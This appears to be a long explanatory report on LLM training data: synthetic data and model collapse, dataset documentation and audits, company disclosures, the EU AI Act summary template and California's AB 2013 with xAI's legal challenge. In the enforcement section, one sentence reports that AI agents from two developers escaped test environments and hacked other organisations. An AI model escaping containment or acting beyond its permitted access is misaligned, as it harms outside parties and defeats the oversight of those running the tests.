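Developers know about the synthetic text they add themselves, but its effects depend on how they make it. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of Common Crawl pages and synthetic text. They made the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which rewrote some web pages as clear, Wikipedia-like prose and others as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

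At large data budgets, a mix of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone had no advantage, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mix with one-third textbooks overtook ordinary pages after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two-thirds textbooks did not. Using a larger model to do the rewriting did not reliably help.

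The ordinary pages in this comparison were not filtered for quality, so some of the gain may come from tidying up text that most developers would have discarded. The team measured loss, not how the models behave as assistants.

Rewriting also makes style more uniform, because one model rewrites millions of pages using only a few prompts. Kang and colleagues found that Common Crawl covered a wider range of words than their synthetic sets, and that words common in the test text but rare in the training text raised the loss. A model asked for Wikipedia-like prose would probably remove a hobbyist's jokes and regional spellings. The rewritten page might also score higher with a quality classifier that favours Wikipedia's style.

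"33 per cent synthetic data" in a published summary could mean either rewritten pages or invented textbooks. A reader would need to know which, and what model and prompts produced them.

### Text from chatbots on the open web

AI text also enters the data by accident, when people post it online and crawlers collect it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as often inevitable, because such text is hard to distinguish from human writing, but does not measure how much there is. The date of a crawl gives a rough indication of the amount. The DataComp-LM pool ends before 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, while the Olmo 3 crawls continue to the end of 2024 and almost certainly contain much more AI text.

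Quality filters may increase the share of model-written text. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it may give higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers. The team then repeated the highest-scoring pages in the training data. If the classifier does favour such pages, a base model could pick up a chatbot's phrasing before any post-training, though nobody has reported testing this for Olmo 3.

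Model-written text included by accident could also affect what a model says about itself. In many chat transcripts online, an assistant names the company that made it. A base model trained on thousands of them might give the same company's name when asked who made it, because that is how the text usually continues. Post-training can teach the right answer, but perhaps not for every language or phrasing. Deliberate rewriting poses less of a risk, since the developer knows which model did the rewriting and can search its output for that model's name. These effects are plausible given next-token prediction, but they are inferred rather than measured.

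### What remains of the model-collapse worry

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this risk in 2024. In their set-up, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it, each new model trains on text from the one before, and the models gradually lose information about the original data, an effect called model collapse.

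Rare material is the easiest to lose. If one document in 1,000 mentions a particular moth, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the moth would have no information about it, and neither would any model trained on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in training as two further sources of error.

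Later work questioned the assumption that generated text replaces human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend towards collapse when each generation's output replaces the original data. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that adding data this way keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

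*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that argues accumulating data only delays it. The outcome seems to depend largely on how much real data remains and whether new human text keeps being added. Keeping old text would preserve the information already in it, but would not supply human writing about anything discovered since.

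Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of model-written data, so their results cannot show whether errors build up over several. Rewritten pages caused no decline at the scales they studied, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. A likely reason is that a rewritten page still carries information from its human author, while an invented textbook contains only what the model had already learned.

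The most severe form of collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep their older crawls, and they have good reason to. A gradual decline in rare facts and unusual styles is harder to rule out, and developers could easily miss it if they check only average loss or a general benchmark.

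## What is dataset documentation, and what has it brought to light?

Dataset documentation usually covers where the data came from, how it was curated, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Developers who reuse a dataset can't read billions of documents before training a model on them, so they need either documentation or their own tools for examining the text. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard formats for documentation. Others have examined widely used datasets and found problems that the existing documentation did not mention.

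### The main formats

The best-known format is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled it on the sheets that come with electronic components. Its seven groups of questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned or labelled it, what people can use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Some questions are demanding, such as whether the people in the data agreed to its use and whether they can withdraw their consent.

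Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all of a datasheet's questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers. They oppose automating the answers, because part of the purpose is to make creators think about what they are doing. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, focus on people. A dataset's creators describe which varieties of language the text uses, who wrote or spoke it, in what situation, and who labelled it. This is hard for web pages because, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out, crawled text often lacks such information. The hobbyist's page about bicycle hubs, for example, may not give the author's age, first language or even name.

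The Dataset Nutrition Label is a short summary, modelled on food labels, for people choosing between datasets. *Data Cards* (2022) presents a longer template from Google. In its provenance section, creators choose from a list of collection methods, such as "scraped or crawled" or "taken from other existing datasets". They then give the source, the dates and what they collected but left out. Knowing what was left out is especially useful for pretraining data, since filters discard most of the text.

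Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is a standard format for describing datasets that software can read as well as people. Search engines can use the description to find a dataset, and training programs can use it to load the data. A complete Croissant file may still contain little about why the dataset's creators chose one filter over another.

### A datasheet for the Pile

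The Pile, the 22-source dataset that Longpre and colleagues split up in their experiments, has a detailed datasheet. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) published it as *Datasheet for the Pile* a year after their research group, EleutherAI, released the dataset.

The Pile's documentation lists the size of each source, the number of documents in it and, for most sources, some indication of the dates. A reader can work out that a model trained on the Pile will have been trained on many court opinions and biomedical papers, and on nothing written after September 2020. The datasheet also describes Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. It states that they came from a private file-sharing site and that nearly all are in copyright. A novelist could not tell from the datasheet whether her own book is included.

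Other answers are less helpful. The answer to whether individuals could be identified from the data is "Not applicable", although the Pile includes more than 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The collection dates for two sources still read "[date]". Biderman and colleagues write that they do not know how much sensitive information, such as health or religion, the data contains, but they expect there is some. For details of filtering, they refer readers to the paper that introduced the dataset.

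The totals also seem to contain an error. The sizes of the 22 sources add up to the stated 825 GiB, but their document counts add up to about 146 million, not the stated 211 million. The larger number probably includes the extra copies of sources that EleutherAI chose to repeat, although the datasheet labels it "unweighted". Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the datasheet gives a count for every source.

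The datasheet would therefore be more useful for predicting what a model knows than for predicting how it behaves. For instance, it contains no measure of political leaning, although Ceron and colleagues later found that the Pile leans left.

### What audits found in the text

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, observe that creators of very large text datasets typically describe how they made them but not what is in them. For example, the Google researchers who made C4 from one month of Common Crawl described their filters and published scripts for recreating the dataset, but did not publish the text itself. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators. One who had worked on C4 said Google's legal department would not let the team publish more than the instructions.

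Running the scripts cost thousands of dollars, so *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* made the resulting text available online to download and search. The paper reported that Google's patent search contributed more text to the filtered version of C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from countries whose patent offices require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations, some made from scanned paper. About half of the pages were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, though a server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives.

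The team also searched C4 for the answers to tests researchers use to compare models. Depending on the test, between 2 and 25 per cent of the texts a model was supposed to produce were already in C4. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by recalling the answers.

The auditors found that in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2 per cent of the words expressing a sentiment were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". A model trained on C4 showed a similar bias when it had to choose which of two people a good or bad description fitted. The auditors note that this does not prove the text caused the model's bias, because they did not compare the model with one trained on text without this difference.

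In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels that developers used to train Google's BERT and the first GPT models. The collection's creators had described it with one paragraph and six statistics, one of which put the total at 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent compared the files and found only 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once. Another 98 files were empty.

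They also collected details of 411,826 books from Smashwords, the website the novels came from, to see how typical the collection was. Romance made up 26 per cent of BookCorpus but 16 per cent of the books on the site. Many of the books carried copyright notices, including an instruction, which appeared 788 times, for readers who had not bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy.

Elazar and colleagues built one tool for counting and another for searching, and used them to compare ten datasets by running the same sixteen analyses on each. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the first Llama model's training data, had at least one exact copy. So did more than 60 per cent of those in the Pile, which is less surprising because its creators repeated some sources on purpose. The team also found personal information, toxic language, questions from well-known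 tests, and thousands of documents that contained only blank space.

Some of these findings are directly relevant to model behaviour. Exact copies make a model more likely to recite text, and a developer who read only that RedPajama followed Llama's list of sources would not have known to remove them. Other findings, such as the blank documents, mainly suggest that nobody had checked the data.

### Missing and wrong licences

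Documentation of a dataset's origins and permitted uses is also often lost when developers merge collections and publish the result under a new name, as MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) explains. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets, and the error rate was above 50 per cent.

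These were fine-tuning datasets, which usually have identifiable creators and a stated licence. The problem is different for pretraining data, because most web pages carry no licence. But pretraining datasets also pass through many organisations. For instance, a developer that takes most of its tokens from Nvidia's collections relies on Nvidia's account of where they came from.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

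The most serious discovery concerned LAION-5B, an index of links to some 5.8 billion images, with their captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

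Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for known abuse images by comparing hashes, so that nobody had to look at the material. The researchers reported matches to an American child-protection organisation, and a Canadian one confirmed them where it could, according to IT World Canada. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that they identified more than 1,000 images after checking only some of the files. Matching hashes can find only images already catalogued, so the true number was probably higher.

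LAION took its datasets offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training. Outsiders could not check this from LAION's index alone, because they would also have needed to know which entries the company removed.

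According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, someone had already flagged a suspicious entry on the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied the following March that the link was dead and that the team had removed it. Nobody seems to have checked the rest of the dataset as a result. A tip from another outsider, who had found a similar caption, later encouraged Thiel to keep investigating.

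Supporters of open data can point out that outsiders found the problem because they could search the index. But publishing the index also gave anyone a list that included links to abuse images. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that nobody should have released a scrape of the whole internet without much more care.

### Why the audits needed the data

The auditors had to search the datasets' contents to make these findings about text and images, because reading documentation alone would not have revealed any of them. But the creators of BookCorpus had stopped distributing it, and Bandy and Vincent obtained their copy through a security flaw on the creators' website. They then reported the flaw. They could not be sure that their copy was the same version Google had used for BERT.

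Outsiders have no copy of the training data for most leading models. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of *The Washington Post*, which analysed C4 because it could not examine the data behind ChatGPT. Analysing C4 can show what a filtered web crawl tends to contain, but not what OpenAI added or removed.

### How complete the documentation is

Hugging Face gives every dataset a page called a dataset card, with suggested headings. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 of these cards and recorded how often each section had at least some of the expected content.

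| Section of the card | Cards with full or partial content |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 68% |
| Structure of the files | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
| How the creators made the dataset | 17% |
| Considerations for use | 9% |

Dataset creators usually provide the information needed to load the data, but they are much less likely to explain where it came from or what problems it might cause. An outsider would need those explanations to understand a model's behaviour.

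Popular datasets tend to have more complete dataset cards. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 cards and found that 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. It is unclear whether good documentation attracts users or popularity gives creators a reason to write it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a smaller study of four hosting sites, found that very few datasets had more than half of the information its checklist required.

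These figures overstate how much readers learn, because a section can be filled in without being informative. Many such surveys would count "Not applicable" as an answer. The studies also cover all kinds of datasets, most of them far smaller than a pretraining corpus. The audit by Islam and Zaman is more relevant to pretraining. The average release in that audit met about a third of the criteria.

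Software could fill some of the gaps. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to extract the missing details from scientific papers about each dataset. This method can gather scattered information in one place, but it cannot recover what the creators never wrote down. It also leaves out the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to encourage.

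### Whether documentation changes what people do

Karen Boyd tested the effect of datasheets on users in a 2021 experiment with 23 participants. She gave them a deliberately problematic dataset for a machine learning task and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and does not show whether the participants would have refused to use the data in a real job with a deadline.

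The people who write documentation seem to get less out of it. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Than, 2022) summarises a study in which Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company. The practitioners answered datasheet questions about data they worked with. They generally did not connect the questions with harms the data might cause, and they often found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

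The dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed had other reasons for writing little documentation. One said that paper reviewers copy an author's stated limitations into their reasons for rejection. A creator of C4 said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit, at least by hand. That creator was one of nine people on the project, none of whom saw the dataset as their main responsibility.

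### What documents written afterwards leave out

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) has since argued that fuller documentation of the usual kind would not solve the problem. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr objects that a list of contents does not explain why anything is there. Teams build datasets through improvised decisions, he writes, and then describe them as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers cannot see the alternatives, so they have little basis for arguing that the team should have chosen differently. One of his examples is the web crawlers that leading developers run, because outsiders do not know what determines which pages they collect.

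The word list used for C4 supports his argument. The developers documented the filter and its purpose, and auditors later measured whose writing it excluded. But the team's reason for using the list unchanged emerged only in an interview. One creator told Orr and Crawford that if the team had edited it, "then we were putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad". The creator also reasoned that the filter probably did not harm the model, because most benchmarks do not mention sex.

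Knowing the filter's effect helps more than knowing the reason for it when predicting how a model will behave, and measuring that effect requires the deleted pages or an exact description of the filter. The reason is more useful to someone who wants to change the decision. For example, a gay health charity whose pages the filter removed could object much more effectively if it knew that nobody had reviewed the list.

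One answer to Orr is to write the documentation earlier. Gebru and colleagues did not mean datasheets to be mainly a way of reflecting on existing data, although *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) describes documentation that way. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) goes further than datasheets and provides a template for setting out requirements before collection starts. Creators record whose needs they considered and how they resolved conflicts between them. With such a record, the C4 team would have had to note that it had adopted the list unchanged, and whether it had asked anyone the list might affect.

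Early documentation also reaches more people. Documentation written after a dataset's release is still useful, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), but by then others may have copied or adapted the dataset without it.

Some developers already publish part of their reasoning. The FineWeb team, for example, explained why it abandoned its first deduplication method, a decision it could settle with benchmark scores. Similar explanations are harder to find for decisions that can't be settled that way, such as those about politics, religion or whose English to keep.

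Developers may also prefer not to keep such records. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given them a reason to reveal less, and a dated memo explaining why a team decided to use pirated books would be valuable evidence for the authors suing it.

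## What do developers disclose, and what does the law require?

Developers of leading models used to decide for themselves how much to publish about their training data. The European Union has required a public summary since August 2025, and California since January 2026. More developers now publish something, but most of it is too general to show what choices they made about the data.

### What companies disclose by choice

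*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. A company earns a point for explaining a practice adequately, whether or not the practice is good. Of the 20 indicators about data, 12 cover how the company acquired it, including the five main sources of each kind of data, and three cover how the company processed it. The other five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can access or recreate it.

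The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The drop in the average overstates how much companies changed. The team made several indicators harder to satisfy, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies seem to have become more secretive. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points under the same new indicators.

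Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on their practices, down from 74 per cent the year before.

Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, as in 2023 and 2024. IBM was an exception, missing only five indicators in total and therefore satisfying at least 15 of the 20 on data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports. An audit that searched the C4 dataset for test answers found that such overlap can be large.

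A company can release a model's parameters without being open about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the parameters of their main models but averaged a score of 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into a model, perhaps because corporate customers ask for this information.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, the largest developers are unlikely to disclose much more unless customers or governments insist.

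### A model card and an open project

The model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a short document describing the model, shows how little a leading developer may volunteer about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the card's passage on training data, which names kinds of source such as data Google acquires or generates in the course of its business, data directly from its workforce, and synthetic data.

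The Olmo 3 report covers the same subject in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. It gives each source's share of the training data and describes each filter, and readers can check these details against the data itself.

A reader of Google's passage learns that Gemini trained on some synthetic text, but not what kind.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must follow a template that the European Commission's AI Office released in July 2025.

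In the template, the provider first identifies itself and the model covered, and states roughly how much data it used. Separate sections then cover public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The last section covers processing, mainly legal matters such as copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so a developer could complete it without explaining how its quality classifier works.

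According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the template covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. This is useful because developers draw the line between pretraining and midtraining in different places, so a rule about pretraining alone would be easy to avoid. However, a summary that combines the stages would not show when a model was trained on a particular kind of text, and that timing made a difference in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments.

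Open Future, a European digital policy group, had proposed its own version of the template. It says the AI Office adopted its categories of data source and its list of the public interests at stake, which include privacy, academic freedom and anti-discrimination as well as copyright. But Open Future also wanted precise figures on the size and composition of the data, and the AI Office accepts broad ranges instead. A range for the total size does not show how much of the data is each kind of text.

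Under the template, developers that crawl websites are asked to name their crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content supplied. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty over the scope of this rule. Even a complete list would probably leave out a hobbyist's small site about bicycle repair, though it would name a large news publisher.

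### How good the summaries are

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collect these summaries and grade them on two scales, described in *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The transparency scale measures whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness scale measures whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it.

The two scales combine the answers to 242 questions, each weighted from 1 to 25 by importance. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the first would score 96 per cent. An A+ requires at least 95 per cent, a C+ 60, a C 50 and a D+ 40.

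AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page that the group keeps up to date, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026. The group had graded 64 of them, including these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
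| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Eleven summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness. Most came from small companies or publicly funded projects, and Adobe was the only large technology company among them. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness.

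These grades show how well a developer filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, and they assume that a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. A well-organised summary containing false figures could therefore score highly. An A+ also does not mean that a reader could predict how the model behaves, because the grades depend on the template's questions.

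AIAL also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include four of IBM's Granite models and two from Writer, although the two companies scored highest in the 2025 transparency index. A company can explain its practices fully to researchers without publishing the document that EU law requires for each model. The list also includes Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model that Anthropic trained with its documents about Claude's character.

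The list is preliminary, and some of the 46 summaries may exist. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, reports that simple searches often failed and that the researchers found several summaries by accident. OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

It can also be unclear whether a model needs its own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL notes that the omission might be allowed if Sol is built on Luna. In future, though, it intends to treat such models as separate because both are powerful enough to pose serious risks.

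### What the summaries leave out

None of the summaries that AIAL examined in August named the websites the provider had crawled, even though the template asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summary listed no crawled domains, so readers could not use it to judge the claim. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

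Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which releases, so readers cannot tell how old the text is or which websites the crawler covered at the time. Listing the releases would take one line and reveal little about how the provider filtered the text.

Some of the wording makes it hard to tell what a company did. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which a developer could write whether it filtered every document or none.

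Google published one summary for a whole family of models, although AIAL says the models and their training differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences. When a newer model behaves differently from its predecessor, a reader can at least compare separate summaries to see whether the developer reported a change in the data.

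The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. xAI may still have removed it. But since child sexual abuse material was found in LAION-5B, any developer that trains on images from the web should be able to explain what it did about such material.

### How the EU enforces the rule

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries. In August, AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all published summaries, as had the Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

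The threat of fines probably explains much of this, but it has not yet closed the gap. In early August, AIAL had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models that it thought needed one (66 per cent). By early December, it had found them for 80 of 126 (63 per cent). The share fell slightly as the group examined more models and companies released new ones.

The Commission began using its powers in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered earlier informal questions, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv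 asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

A company must answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual sales for breaking the rules.

The AI Office's most prominent cases so far concern other parts of the Act. In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Those replies concern the hacks, not the training summaries.

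AIAL argues that developers probably break the law by publishing low-quality summaries, as well as by publishing none. The AI Office has not yet decided how much detail makes a summary "sufficiently detailed". Its first decisions on this will matter more to outsiders than the number of summaries, because a developer can publish one for every model without naming a single website.

### California's twelve topics

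California's AB 2013, which the state enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics that the law lists:

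| Subject | What the summary must cover |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Content | The kinds of data; the number of data points; whether any is protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights; whether it includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information |
| Preparation | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data; whether it used synthetic data |
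| Timing | When the developer collected the data; when it first used the data |
| Purpose | How the data serves the purpose of the system |

Developers can give the number of data points as a range. They must update the summary before releasing a substantial change, which can include retraining or fine-tuning. The law applies to companies of any size and has no general exemption for models with downloadable parameters, so a small firm that substantially modifies an open model and releases it to the public has the same duty as OpenAI. The law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence.

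Unlike the processing section of the European template, AB 2013 explicitly covers data cleaning. But a developer might say only that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety, which would be true of almost any filter. The question about synthetic data likewise requires little more than a yes or no.

AB 2013 also contains no penalties. A state assembly committee said the law would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

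OpenAI's disclosure lists four broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the disclosure, the company began collecting data around 2018. The disclosure groups data from across OpenAI's systems, so it would not show whether the company changed its sources between models.

xAI's disclosure also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company calls it a "high-level, limited disclosure" that does not reveal its trade secrets. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might learn from such summaries which source to investigate and roughly when the developer collected the data, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a list of individual works.

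California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, proposed to let copyright holders ask developers whether their works were in the training data. In the UK, the House of Commons rejected amendments that would have made developers disclose their use of copyrighted works. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required the government to report on copyright and AI, including transparency.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

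xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, just before AB 2013 took effect. In January 2026, it asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. It made three constitutional arguments.

The first concerns the US constitution's ban on the government taking private property for public use without paying for it, which the Supreme Court has held can protect trade secrets. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets because they are valuable to rivals and it works hard to hide them. Once a secret is published, its owner can no longer keep others from using it, and California offers no compensation.

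xAI uses legal data as an example of why sources matter commercially. Most developers would think to collect judgments from court websites, but one that also used less obvious collections might build a better model. If it had to name those collections, competitors could quickly obtain them too.

Second, xAI argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish particular information. It asks for the test called strict scrutiny, under which the law could stand only if California proved that it had a compelling reason for the rule and had drawn it narrowly. The company says consumers care how a model performs and would learn more from tests, such as those xAI already publishes on political bias. It argues that only competitors have the skill and motive to use details about datasets.

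Tests measure some behaviour, such as an assistant's political leaning, better than a summary of the training data could predict it. But testers find only what they think to look for, so a company that tests for bias only in English would miss the more favourable answers about China's government that models give in Chinese.

xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague. It defines neither "dataset" nor how general a "high-level" summary can be, so a cautious developer might reveal more than it has to.

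California responds that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, which the state can require more easily than other speech. It says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. It also says the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which receives less protection, and applied a more lenient test than xAI wanted. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised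 xAI for relying on generalisations and hypothetical examples about the industry.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

Several outside groups supported California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products, and that California's law does not seem to burden xAI unduly. Another brief, from AI researchers and two policy organisations, argues that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes that brief's warning that undisclosed data can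 conceal personal information, test questions and illegal material.

Auditors of public datasets have found all three, but only by searching the data. The researchers' examples therefore support giving outsiders access to the data more than they support AB 2013 as companies now interpret it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* makes the broader criticism that current policies often fall short of their aims.

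California's defence may limit what the law can achieve. By stressing that it wants only general descriptions, the state weakens xAI's claim about trade secrets, but this would also make it harder to demand details of a filter or a mix of sources later. xAI has already published a summary that it says reveals no trade secrets, so its case depends on California demanding more than that summary contains.

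At the hearing on 18 November 2026, one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, leaving the constitutional questions open. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other laws that require AI companies to publish information, including those unrelated to training data.

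## What could outsiders do with detailed documentation?

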